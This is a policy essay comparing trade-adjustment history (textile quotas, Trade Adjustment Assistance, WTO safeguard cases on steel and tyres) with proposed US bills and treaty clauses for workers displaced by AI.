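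The limits also lasted much longer than governments had promised. The arrangements of 1962 and 1974 both described special measures for "the next few years", but countries extended the 1974 arrangement five times, according to *The phase-out of the multifiber arrangement* by the Dutch research organisation SOMO. Protected producers and exporters who profited from quotas both wanted renewal. The limits on China were different because the special clause expired in 2008, and importing countries could no longer use it to press China for another extension.

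### Counting clothes and counting AI

Customs officers could enforce textile quotas because clothes are physical goods that cross borders. The US and Chinese governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2005) set a quota for each product, such as 19,666,049 dozen cotton trousers in 2006. For every commercial shipment of these products, apart from small samples, China had to send American customs an electronic message with a serial number, the product category, the quantity and a code for the manufacturer. Customs refused goods without a matching message. If customs let in more than a quota allowed, it deducted the excess from the next year's quota.

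Firms still evaded the limits. In November 2005 American inspectors set out to check 195 suspicious factories in countries through which Chinese goods might be passing. They found 70 closed, and 24 refused to let them in. They judged 50 of the others likely to be involved in illegal re-routing and found evidence of it at three, according to Jones. EU clothing imports from Hong Kong also jumped in 2006. *Key developments in the EU clothing market in 2006* suggests that this was partly because companies legally moved production, which many could do quickly because they had factories on both sides of the border with mainland China.

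AI use inside firms would be much harder to count than textile imports. A bank can run a model in its own building, so nothing passes through customs. There is also no obvious unit, because an hour of computing time, which a cloud provider can measure, might replace a clerk or help a nurse. Firms could describe AI as ordinary software, much as textile exporters could switch from cotton to other fibres.

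Advanced chips are easier to count, and large data centres are hard to hide. Limits on them might slow AI as a whole, but would not single out the uses that eliminate jobs. A government could also require licences for AI services sold from abroad.

An importing country could also enforce a textile quota at its own ports, whether or not it trusted the exporter. With AI, many of the job losses would come from decisions by a country's own firms, which its government could restrict without a treaty. It would need a foreign partner mainly to stop rival firms from taking the market share its own firms gave up. To check the partner's compliance, it would have to know what was happening inside offices in another country.

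## Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States

President Kennedy needed support from both the unions and southern members of Congress to lower tariffs in 1962. He had promised the southern members protection for textiles, and the unions got Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that promised income support and retraining to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Unlike the textile quotas, the programme did not restrict imports.

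In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that if lower tariffs make a country richer overall, its government can tax the people who gain and pay the people who lose, leaving nobody worse off. In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers union, proposed such aid to a presidential commission on trade, which rejected it by 16 votes to 1. Kennedy, then a new senator, put a similar plan into a bill. His promise of aid in the 1960 campaign helped him win organized labour's endorsement, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth.

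In Putnam's terms, the aid was meant to enlarge the win-set for an opening agreement.

### From no approvals to 1.3 million

Under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that these imports were the major cause of their job loss. Those who succeeded could receive up to 75 percent of their old wage for a year, including ordinary unemployment insurance. They could also get help with the cost of moving, and another 26 weeks of payments if they were in training.

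For more than six years, the government approved none of the 26 applications that workers filed. Congress had tightened the wording during negotiations, the tariff commission read it even more strictly, and the White House paid little attention. The first approvals came in November 1969. Unions had backed tariff cuts in return for help that took seven years to arrive, and in the early 1970s the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, opposed the programme for a time.

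Congress tried again in the Trade Act of 1974, which raised the benefits, loosened the eligibility test and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. The government certified 1.3 million workers for assistance between 1975 and 1981, about half of them in 1980. The same law created "fast-track" authority, under which Congress votes on a finished trade deal without amending it. This helps American negotiators because foreign governments hesitate to make their best offers if Congress can rewrite the deal afterwards.

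That surge made the programme a target. In 1981 Congress cut the allowances at President Reagan's request, and his administration judged claims much more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. The number of applications also fell, and one expert suspected that many workers thought the programme no longer existed.

Later expansions mostly accompanied trade legislation. The North American Free Trade Agreement brought coverage for workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002 Democrats demanded a larger programme in return for their votes on new trade negotiating authority, and they got a tax credit for health insurance and coverage for workers who made components of goods that faced import competition.

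The 2009 expansion was different because it was part of a law to fight the recession. It covered service workers for the first time and paid allowances for up to two and a half years to people in training. It also added wage insurance for workers over 50, which covered up to $10,000 of the difference in pay if they took a new job that paid less. About 280,000 workers were certified in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980. The programme lapsed in 2022, when Congress failed to renew it, and now serves only workers approved before then.

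### Did the aid help workers?

Equitable Growth summarizes the three evaluations of the programme by Mathematica, a policy research organization. Mathematica's 1981 study surveyed laid-off workers who began receiving the aid in 1976, compared them with jobless workers who received only unemployment insurance, and concluded that the aid did little to reduce recipients' losses. A second study, of people who received the aid in the late 1980s, found that the programme reached the right people but that its training did not substantially raise their earnings in the first three years.

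The third study, published in 2012, followed workers for four years. By the end, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers outside the programme, and by some measures were slightly ahead. But they had earned so little while training that they were still worse off overall, even counting the payments they received. The study estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, excluding any benefit from freer trade.

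These comparisons may be biased because workers who enter a retraining programme may differ from those who don't in ways that researchers cannot observe. A machinist who expects to find work next month has little reason to enrol, so the participants may include more people with poor prospects, which would make the programme look worse than it is. The 2012 study acknowledged this problem and warned that four years may have been too short a period and that the Great Recession may have distorted the results.

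The economist Benjamin Hyman got around the first problem in a 2018 paper. A Labor Department investigator decided each petition for aid, and some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. If workers cannot choose their investigator, whether they get a lenient one is almost random. Suppose lenient investigators approve 80 percent of petitions and strict ones approve 60 percent, and workers assigned to lenient investigators later earn $10,000 more on average. The only relevant difference between the groups is the extra 20 percent who got aid, so the aid must have raised those workers' earnings by an average of $10,000 divided by 0.2, or $50,000.

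Those approval rates are invented, but the $50,000 is close to Hyman's estimate. Using 20 years of census data, he estimated that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up roughly $10,000 in income during training. They were also more likely to change industries and to move to places with better jobs. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short.

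Hyman and Mathematica may disagree partly because their studies covered different lengths of time. For example, a worker might lose $10,000 a year during two years of training and then earn $3,000 a year more than she otherwise would have. She would be $14,000 behind after four years but $4,000 ahead after ten. Hyman's method is also limited to measuring the effect on borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. Workers with clear-cut cases may benefit more or less.

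A separate study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that wage insurance raised workers' chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years, and their total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The study compared workers just over 50, the minimum age for the insurance, with similar workers just under it. The government's extra revenue more than covered the cost of the insurance.

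The aid probably helped many of the workers who got it, at least in its later and better-funded forms, but most displaced workers did not get it. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, including those displaced by imports from other countries, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Many who qualified waited months or years for help.

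Whole towns received even less help. A fund for places that lost jobs because of the North American Free Trade Agreement took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total.

### Did it buy support for trade agreements?

Two studies suggest that the aid softened opposition to trade. In a 2011 study described by Equitable Growth, the political scientist Yotam Margalit used applications for the aid to measure how many jobs each area had lost to foreign competition before the 2004 presidential election. Voters punished the president's party more for these job losses than for others, especially where the government had rejected a larger share of applicants. Margalit checked whether officials had rejected more claims in Democratic areas, which would have produced the same pattern, and found that they had not.

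Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc studied demands for trade protection instead of votes. In 25 years of data, counties with a stronger record of successful aid petitions were less likely to produce petitions for tariff relief. Rejected aid petitions had no such effect. A third study, by Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You, links higher approval rates for aid petitions to slightly lower support for Donald Trump in 2016.

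These findings are encouraging, but they concern public mood in places that received aid and don't show that the aid changed the outcome of any vote on a trade agreement. Margalit's result may also reflect the harm done by refusing aid more than the good done by granting it, since an official rejection gives applicants something to be angry about.

The bargain worked better with legislators than with unions. Congress renewed or enlarged the programme with the major trade laws of 1974, 1993 and 2002, which suggests that party leaders believed it won votes, though nobody can say whether those laws would have failed without it. Union support was already breaking down by the 1970s. A 1971 assessment concluded that the programme had failed to neutralize resistance to liberal trade policy. Unions came to call it "burial insurance" because it gave workers a small payment after they lost jobs that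 the unions wanted the government to save.

Unions had good reasons for this view. The workers who lobby and vote through their unions before an agreement mostly still have jobs and want to keep them. The aid reaches them only after a layoff, when many have lost touch with the union and cannot easily organize. A tariff cut also stays in force until a government reverses it, while the aid depended on Congress to renew it and on each administration to apply it generously. A union leader who remembered the 26 rejected applications, or the cuts of 1981, would have discounted any promise of future help. American workers also often lose their health insurance with their jobs, so they had more to lose than workers in countries where coverage does not depend on an employer.

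Conservatives and business groups also opposed the programme, calling it wasteful and fearing that it would lead to a larger welfare state. Their pressure kept it small, which made it less useful to the workers whose support it was meant to win.

In June 2015 opponents of trade agreements used the bargain to try to block one. President Obama wanted fast-track authority to complete the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries. Republican leaders in the House of Representatives had arranged the votes so that the authority could go forward only if the aid for workers also passed. Most House Democrats voted against the aid, which their party had long supported, to block the authority. Many Republicans also voted against the aid because they disliked the programme, and the measure failed.

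The victory was brief, because Congress passed the trade authority separately later that month and renewed the aid in another bill. Andrew Dunn, a law student writing for the labour law blog OnLabor, describes the renewal as part of the compromise that secured the authority. But the first vote showed that the unions' allies were willing to lose the aid if that would stop the agreement.

Tying aid to trade deals may also have made the programme easier to neglect once the deals stopped. By 2022 neither party's leaders were asking Congress to approve a large tariff-cutting agreement, so nobody needed to offer help for displaced workers in exchange for votes. Equitable Growth advises against using aid for workers displaced by AI as a bargaining chip, partly because disputes over what is offered in return would delay even technical fixes.

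That advice has a drawback, because the link to trade deals also got the programme created and, several times, enlarged. Without that link, supporters of aid have to win a majority for it on its own merits.

### Bills to help workers displaced by AI

Members of Congress have returned to the idea. In the year to March 2026, they introduced six bills specifically about AI's effect on jobs, most of them on data and training, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the research organization GovAI. Larger proposals had followed by October, when CBS News reported on a series of them in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The table compares four bills on AI with one that would revive the trade programme.

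| Bill | Date | Whom it would help | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | December 2025 | A study would propose an answer | Better data and a plan for rapid aid |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act | March 2026 | Workers displaced by trade | The lapsed programme, with easier entry |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | July 2026 | Workers whom labour-market data show to be at risk | Training accounts, tuition, grants to employers |
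| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | Workers, jobseekers and communities affected by AI | Training, paid work, a stronger safety net |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | The unemployed in general, with extra help for those displaced by AI | Longer and higher benefits, pay during retraining |

The first of these, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, is the most cautious and has sponsors from both parties. It would give the Labor Department $1 million to study a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program", drawing on the lessons of the trade programme. The study would have to propose how much evidence a worker needs, whether to judge petitions singly or by group, and whether to give preliminary approval before a full check. It could also consider using AI to help process petitions. The department would have two years to publish it. Roll Call's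 *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that experts at a Senate hearing in July 2026 expected AI to have a bigger effect by changing tasks than by causing mass unemployment. If they are right, two years is a reasonable time to wait for the study.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, predicted serious displacement in traditional white-collar work within two to five years, according to a summary from his office (2026). His bill would limit a tax break that lets companies deduct much of their investment in AI data centres early, and put the revenue into a fund for workers. The fund could pay for retraining and part of the tuition for degrees in fields with worker shortages. It could also give grants to employers that agree to keep or redeploy staff, and recover the money if they broke the agreement. It could test wage insurance, which is supported by some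 of the best evidence from the trade programme. The Labor Department would review the fund after four to five years and advise Congress whether to keep it.

In *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona also proposes that industry pay, with the companies that benefit most from AI financing a federal trust fund. The presidents of two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, endorsed the bill. Unions may therefore be more open to this kind of aid than the phrase "burial insurance" suggests, although they could endorse help for workers without accepting AI in return.

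Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, published the most generous plan as a draft. It would mainly strengthen ordinary unemployment insurance, which varies widely between states. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. When the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, benefits could last 52 weeks, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would also set a floor for weekly payments. A worker who earned $13,000 in her best recent quarter, or $1,000 a week, would get at least $750 a week unless her state's maximum was lower.

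Wyden's plan adds "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after AI displaces them, and an allowance for jobseekers the current system misses, such as gig workers. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents it alongside a separate tax on data centres to fund help for workers. The 8.5 percent unemployment threshold for the longest benefits could be a weakness, because AI might displace most of the people in a few occupations without raising the general unemployment rate that high.

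Maria Monroe argued in July that unemployment insurance would not be enough if AI displaced workers on a very large scale, and called for other policies as well (*Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, 2026). This insurance suits someone who will soon find similar work, but it does less for a translator whose occupation is disappearing.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

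The trade programme required officials to decide why each group of workers had lost their jobs. Imports at least leave records, so an investigator can compare a shoe factory's falling sales with customs data on a surge of foreign shoes. Even so, the test shut out every applicant at first and delayed help for many later ones. Hyman's study was possible only because investigators disagreed so often about similar cases.

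AI leaves much less evidence outside the firm. Suppose an insurance company buys software that drafts decisions on claims. Over the next two years, the company leaves 60 clerks' posts vacant, moves 40 jobs abroad and, after a bad quarter, lays off 100 people. The software may have made all three steps easier without being the sole reason for any of them. The people who would have filled the 60 vacant posts don't know that they would have been hired, and they cannot file a petition.

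Companies already have to give notice of mass layoffs. Under the bipartisan PREPARE bill, if AI was a substantial factor, the notice would have to include a good-faith estimate of the percentage of job losses it caused. Dunn reports that New York State already uses a simpler version, a checkbox on its layoff notices. But employers' reports may be unreliable. A company may attribute layoffs to AI to please investors, or to weak demand to avoid bad publicity. A firm that loses its customers to a rival with better AI may have no AI of its own to report.

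GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers at risk. Two of the proposals largely avoid this problem. Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), would not require workers to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of a job loss. Officials would give priority to groups that show signs of trouble in data on wages, hiring or benefit claims, including recent graduates in fields where hiring has slowed. Wyden's longer unemployment benefits would not depend on why a worker lost the job.

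The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours help for people who lose a job for any reason. President Nixon similarly proposed in 1973 to phase out trade aid in favour of better unemployment benefits for everyone. General aid is faster, and it is fairer because it doesn't pay a well-paid analyst more than a laid-off cleaner just because software took the analyst's job. But it costs more, and workers may not see it as compensation for AI, so it may do less to reconcile them to the technology.

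The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would revive the trade programme but loosen its test for job losses linked to imports. Imports would only have to contribute to a job loss, whereas the old law required that they "contributed importantly". A single worker could file the petition for a group, and workers could also qualify if their firm's exports had fallen. These changes might bring in many people whom the old programme missed, but a clerk replaced by software within the United States would still not qualify. Before the programme expired, Senator Gary Peters had proposed extending it to workers who lost their jobs to automation.

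### Aid without an AI treaty

In 1962 the aid was part of a bargain that also included a round of tariff cuts with foreign governments. None of the bills for workers displaced by AI offers help in return for accepting an international agreement on AI, and Congress has no AI treaty before it to which it could attach them.

Some supporters of these bills want a different exchange, in which workers get help and the country keeps developing AI quickly. Jim Banks, the Republican who introduced the PREPARE Act, said in a press release from Senator Hassan, a Democratic co-sponsor, that he wants workers to have the skills "to stay ahead of China". Another co-sponsor, Jon Husted, linked the bill to winning the global innovation race, Wilkinson reported for FedScoop. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, made the same connection in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements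 from Senator Mark Kelly. Warner opposes a moratorium on data centres because he thinks China would move faster, according to TechCrunch's *A 'pound of flesh' from data centers*, and he proposes his fund for workers instead.

Sponsors may say such things mainly to attract colleagues who worry about China, and the bills would help workers whatever the motive. But the two-country game implies that if these programmes worked well, an American president would have less reason to seek a treaty that slowed AI.

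A treaty that restrained AI would need a different kind of compensation. It would protect the clerk's job, but people who build data centres, work for AI companies or own shares in them could lose out. A government that wanted to widen the win-set would need to compensate them, and none of the bills is designed to do that. A safety agreement would affect few jobs, so its passage probably would not depend on a bargain over aid.

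The trade programme's record also gives reason to doubt that aid would much reduce the demand for restraint on AI. The programme reached a small minority of the people who lost their jobs to imports, and those still employed never came to see it as a substitute for their jobs. Aid on that scale would leave most of the unrest over AI in place.

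## Safeguards in the World Trade Organization

A safeguard lets a country temporarily suspend some terms of a trade agreement, without breaking the agreement, when a surge of imports seriously injures one of its industries. A government can then agree to cut tariffs without knowing which industries the cuts will hurt, because it can lawfully respond later. Adjustment assistance instead leaves the terms unchanged and helps the workers who lose from the agreement.

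### The rules

The United States wrote a detailed escape clause into its 1942 trade agreement with Mexico and then proposed a similar one for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. The resulting Article XIX let a country suspend a tariff cut if the cut and "unforeseen developments" had together raised imports enough to cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers.

Governments at first applied this test generously. In one early case, Czechoslovakia complained after the United States withdrew a tariff cut on women's fur felt hats. In 1951 a working party of GATT members decided that American officials could have foreseen a change in hat fashions, but not how much it would affect competition. According to the WTO legal guide *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, the working party found the evidence of serious injury inconclusive and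 gave the United States the benefit of the doubt. It accepted that a government might feel obliged to protect an uncompetitive industry because the local area had no other jobs.

Since 1995 the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* has set out a much stricter procedure. A government must first hold a public investigation and establish that imports of the product have increased, in absolute terms or relative to domestic production. If a country imports a steady 100,000 bicycles a year while its own output falls from 400,000 to 250,000, imports rise from 25 to 40 percent of domestic production, which counts as an increase.

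The government must also show serious injury, meaning a significant overall impairment of the industry's position, or a clear and imminent threat of it. Investigators look at employment alongside market share, sales, output, productivity, use of capacity and profits, so layoffs in an otherwise thriving industry would probably not be enough.

Next, the government needs objective evidence that imports caused the injury, and it must not blame imports for harm that had other causes. If the bicycle makers also lost sales in a recession, investigators have to separate the effect of the recession from the effect of imports. The agreement does not repeat the old condition about unforeseen developments, but in 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled that it still applied.

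A government that passes these tests may restrict imports only as far as necessary, and normally must treat all countries' goods alike. The barrier can last up to four years, or eight if it is still needed and the industry is adjusting. If it lasts more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals. A bicycle tariff might start at 30 percent, then fall to 20 and then 10. Once the tariff ends, the government generally cannot impose another safeguard on bicycles for as long as the first one lasted, or for two years if that is longer.

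The importing country should also compensate exporting countries, for instance by cutting tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation within 30 days, the exporting countries may withdraw trade concessions of equal value. However, they must wait three years if the safeguard follows the rules and responds to an absolute rise in imports. Exporters could retaliate against the bicycle tariff within months, because imports rose only relative to domestic production.

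The bar on retaliation depends on whether the safeguard is lawful, which nobody rules on when the safeguard is imposed. Exporting countries have mostly waited for a WTO ruling against a safeguard before retaliating, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Tire Imports*.

The agreement also banned voluntary export restraints, in which an exporting country agrees to restrict its own shipments. Governments had used them to limit imports of cars, steel and semiconductors without invoking Article XIX, according to the WTO's *Safeguard measures*.

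### Why an exception should have a price

Governments are likely to abuse an exception that carries no penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, use a model to show how large the penalty should be. Two governments have agreed to keep trade open, but each faces pressure from domestic firms that varies unpredictably from year to year. The stronger the pressure, the more a government would gain by raising a barrier that year. It can comply, use the exception and accept the penalty, or break the agreement, which permanently ends cooperation between the two countries.

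Suppose that a government would gain 1 from a barrier in an ordinary year, 4 in a bad year and 9 in a crisis, and that it values the agreement's future at 6. The table shows its best choice at four invented penalty levels.

| Penalty | Ordinary year (gain 1) | Bad year (gain 4) | Crisis (gain 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Uses exception | Uses exception | Uses exception |
| 3 | Complies | Uses exception | Uses exception |
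| 5 | Complies | Complies | Uses exception |
| 8 | Complies | Complies | Breaks agreement |

If the penalty for using the exception is 0.5, the government restricts imports every year, so the agreement achieves nothing. If the penalty is 5, the government restricts imports only in a crisis. Using the exception then leaves it 4 better off, while breaking the agreement would leave it 3 better off, since it would gain 9 but lose future benefits worth 6. If the penalty is 8, using the exception in a crisis would leave the government only 1 better off, so it breaks the agreement instead. If each country has a one in ten chance of a crisis every year, an agreement with a penalty of 8 has about a 12 percent chance of lasting ten years.

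The example simplifies by fixing the value of the agreement's future, which in the full model depends partly on the penalty.

A penalty is also useful because outsiders cannot see how much political pressure a government faces. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) also studies agreements in which governments have this private information. A government can easily exaggerate the pressure, but it will not pay a penalty that exceeds what the barrier is worth to it. No one has to force it to pay, because paying preserves its reputation and its place in the agreement. An international organization only has to check that it has paid and inform the other governments.

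Governments have tended to choose the exceptions that require them to give up less, as the model predicts. They used Article XIX, which entitled exporters to compensation, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell below "fair value", require no compensation, and governments used them more than 2,000 times in the three decades after 1970. These counts exaggerate the difference, because anti-dumping cases are often smaller. But the WTO's founders also concluded that governments preferred the less demanding exceptions, and they introduced the three-year bar on retaliation partly to make safeguards more attractive relative to the alternatives.

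### The steel tariffs of 2002–2003

In June 2001 the Bush administration asked the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, to investigate steel imports. The commission found that imports were injuring producers of many kinds of steel. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of 8 to 30 percent on ten categories of steel for three years. He exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan, which had free-trade agreements with the United States. American trade officials later defended the tariffs as "breathing space" for the industry to restructure (USTR 2003).

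The European Union requested talks two days after Bush signed the order, according to a timeline from the European Commission. Seven other WTO members, including Japan, China and Brazil, joined the case. A WTO panel ruled against all ten tariffs in July 2003, and the Appellate Body upheld most of its findings that November.

The lawyer Patterson (2003) points out in *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel* that the ruling concerned the commission's reasoning more than American law. The commission had attributed the surge in imports to financial crises in Asia and Russia, a strong dollar and a strong American economy. The Appellate Body did not dispute this but found that the commission had failed to explain how these events led to more steel imports. The commission had also failed to explain adequately why it considered the increase recent, sudden, sharp and significant enough.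 When it assessed the damage, it had also counted imports from the four countries exempted from the tariffs.

The EU prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports and chose goods from states important in presidential elections. Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December, 11 days before the retaliation would have begun. He and his advisers denied any connection and cited changed economic circumstances. Many people doubted this, according to Patterson, because the commission had issued its report on those circumstances almost three months earlier. Scoop's *U.S. Disagrees With WTO On Steel Duties* (2003) reported that the commission had found a small benefit to steelmakers and a small harm to the wider economy from the tariffs.

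The agreement survived. Steelmakers got more than 20 months of protection, the United States eventually complied, and the dispute did not become a trade war. But the United States faced almost no penalty for breaking the safeguard rules until the EU was about to retaliate, because WTO rulings do not compensate exporters for past losses. A government that expects litigation to take 20 months can therefore plan on protecting an industry for that long.

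The EU's choice of targets also helps explain why its threat was effective. The threat put jobs at risk in American export industries, which gave their workers and employers a reason to oppose the steel tariffs. Fear of these job losses probably helped to end the safeguard, which had itself resulted from fear of job loss.

### The tyre tariffs of 2009

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted a special safeguard for all products in addition to the textile clause. Until December 2013, any member could restrict a Chinese product without restricting the same product from other countries. The member had to show only "material injury", a lower standard than serious injury, and imports had to be a significant cause, but not necessarily the main one.

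Congress wrote this safeguard into American law in October 2000, in the same statute that let the president give Chinese goods normal tariff treatment once China joined the WTO. The pairing fits Rosendorff and Milner's view that exceptions make agreements easier to reach. But for the first several years, the safeguard did nothing for American workers. Industries filed six petitions and the trade commission found market disruption in four cases, but President Bush refused to act each time, saying import barriers were not in the national economic interest.

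The United Steelworkers union, which represents tyre workers, filed the seventh petition in April 2009. Imports of Chinese tyres had risen from 14.6 million in 2004 to 46 million in 2008, while American output had fallen from 218 million to 160 million. The tyre companies did not support the petition, and some opposed it. Seven of the ten companies that made tyres in the United States also had subsidiaries or joint ventures in China.

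The commission voted 4 to 2 that Chinese tyres were disrupting the market. The two dissenters blamed the recession and the companies' own decision to move production of cheap tyres abroad. President Obama imposed an extra tariff of 35 percent in the first year, 30 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third, which was less than the commission had recommended.

China took the case to the WTO and lost, first before a panel in December 2010 and then on appeal in September 2011. This was the first time WTO judges had upheld a safeguard against a challenge. The lower standard of injury helped the United States, and the judges were more willing than in the steel case to defer to the commission. They considered it inappropriate to choose between the commission's majority and its dissenters.

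China also responded to Obama's decision by announcing, two days later, an investigation into whether American companies were dumping chicken and auto parts. The commerce ministry denied that this was retaliation, according to domain-b's *China begins anti-dumping probe on US chicken, auto parts* (2009). ABC News' *Tire tariffs provoke China threat to U.S. auto parts, chicken* reported that China filed its WTO complaint the day after announcing the investigation.

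In 2010 China imposed anti-dumping duties of 50.3 to 53.4 percent on the American chicken producers that had cooperated with its investigation, as well as anti-subsidy duties. The United States had exported more than 600,000 tonnes of chicken to China in 2009, and these exports fell by 90 percent, according to the US Trade Representative. The industry estimated its lost sales at about $1 billion. The WTO later ruled for the United States.

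China's entry terms barred it from openly retaliating against a safeguard of this kind for the first three years. The tyre tariffs expired just as that period ended, in September 2012. Anti-dumping duties let China respond much sooner, though it eventually lost a case over them. Lowering the official penalty for a safeguard may therefore not lower the actual penalty if the exporting country can retaliate in other ways.

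The tariffs probably did little for tyre workers. The economists Gary Hufbauer and Sean Lowry estimated in 2012 that higher tyre prices had cost American buyers $1.1 billion in 2011 and that the tariffs had saved at most 1,200 jobs. That comes to about $900,000 per job (Conversable Economist, 2012). According to the trade journalist Davis, the cost estimate relies mainly on comparing average import values before and after September 2009. CNN Money's *Obama got tough on China. It cost U.S. jobs and raised prices* (2017) reported that the average price of Chinese tyres rose from about $31 to $39.

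Both numbers are uncertain. Rubber and oil also became more expensive, so tyre prices would probably have risen somewhat without the tariffs, and the true cost may be lower. The 1,200 jobs are the rise in the industry's employment over two years, when the economy was recovering from a deep recession. *Did China Tire Safeguard Save U.S. Workers?*, by Chung, Lee and Osang, compares the industry with what would probably have happened without the tariffs. It finds no gain in employment or wages, because tyres from other countries completely replaced the missing Chinese ones. Between 2009 and 2011, imports from China fell from 45.6 million tyres to 29.7 million, while total imports rose from 125 million to 150 million.

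Obama nevertheless told Congress in 2012 that "over a thousand Americans" were working because of the tariffs. A safeguard that protects few workers can still help a leader defend an open trade agreement, at least until workers notice how few it protects.

### Safeguards and their rivals in 2025 and 2026

Governments are using safeguards more often. In October 2026 the WTO's safeguards committee reviewed measures on 39 products, 11 of them steel or other metal goods (WTO, 2026). Several governments commented on steel measures by the European Union and Britain, and on reports that the EU might investigate imports of some hybrid cars. The WTO also published notices of new cases that autumn, including *The Philippines launches safeguard investigation on pork* (2026) and *EU launches safeguard investigation into certain composite input materials* (2026).

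But governments have raised some of the broadest new trade barriers without using safeguards. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from most countries under a law on national emergencies, without finding that imports had injured any particular industry. In 2026 the United States applied a 10 percent surcharge on imports. WTO members examined the surcharge in their committee on balance-of-payments restrictions, and it ended on 24 July, according to the WTO (2026).

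The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that American law also allows tariffs for national security reasons and in response to foreign trade barriers. WTO members can also renegotiate a tariff commitment permanently, an option they discussed in November 2026 (WTO, *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns*, 2026). The WTO (2026) reported that new tariffs and similar barriers increased sharply in the first half of 2026 and that the total in force reached a record.

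Rosendorff and Milner's model would predict much of this. A safeguard requires an investigation, proof of injury and a time limit, and a government can avoid all three by calling a tariff a security measure. The risk of losing a case also deters governments less than it did. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, whose ruling had preceded the end of the steel tariffs, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few members to hear appeals. A government that lost before a panel could then stall the case by appealing. The growing use of safeguards suggests that many countries still prefer to act within the rules, but a well-designed exception cannot restrain a government that has easier ways to avoid its commitments.

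### A safeguard clause for AI services

An AI agreement could include a safeguard too, but the right design depends on whether the agreement opens markets or limits the use of AI.

If several countries agreed to let one another's companies sell AI services freely, their agreement would need its own exception, because the Agreement on Safeguards covers only goods. The WTO's rules on services left safeguards to later negotiations, according to UNCTAD.

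The exception might apply if unemployment in a group of exposed occupations, such as clerical work, rose by 2 percentage points within a year. The government could then restrict foreign AI services in those occupations for up to two years, and extend the restriction only if it was helping the affected workers retrain.

The government would have to prove that its firms were buying more foreign AI services, which it could do using bills from cloud and software providers. It would also have to prove that these services, rather than a recession or domestic AI, had caused the job losses, which would be difficult. The trade commission split over what had caused the decline in American tyre making, even though it had detailed data on every foreign tyre that entered the country.

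The clause would also need a different definition of injury. The Agreement on Safeguards protects domestic producers, assuming that whatever harms them also harms their workers. But a bank that replaces its clerks with foreign software suffers no injury and probably makes more money. Workers and employers were already on opposite sides in the tyre case, and with AI this would be normal. Investigators would therefore have to measure harm to an occupation rather than an industry.

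The likely abuse is protectionism. For example, foreign AI services might displace 40,000 clerks in a country and domestic ones 20,000. If the government shut out the foreign services and domestic companies took over three-quarters of their business, 50,000 clerks would lose their jobs instead of 60,000. The domestic companies' business would more than double, much as the tyre tariffs helped Thai and Indonesian factories. A government could present the restriction as help for clerks when its main aim was to help its own AI industry.

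One remedy would be to require a government that limits foreign AI to place the same limits on domestic AI in the affected occupations. The government could still protect clerks' jobs, but it could not use the limits to favor its own software companies.

### A safeguard clause for a restraint agreement

Suppose countries agree to limit the use of AI in customer service and bookkeeping, with a clause that lets any of them suspend the limits temporarily.

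Lost business would be a good trigger for this clause. A country might qualify, for example, if its exports of call-centre services fell by 15 percent in a year while those of countries with heavier AI use grew. A jump in unemployment would be a poor trigger, because it could be a reason either to keep the limits or to drop them. If AI is displacing workers in spite of the limits, the country needs stricter ones, but if its companies are laying off staff because they have lost customers to foreign rivals that use more AI, the limits are part of the problem.

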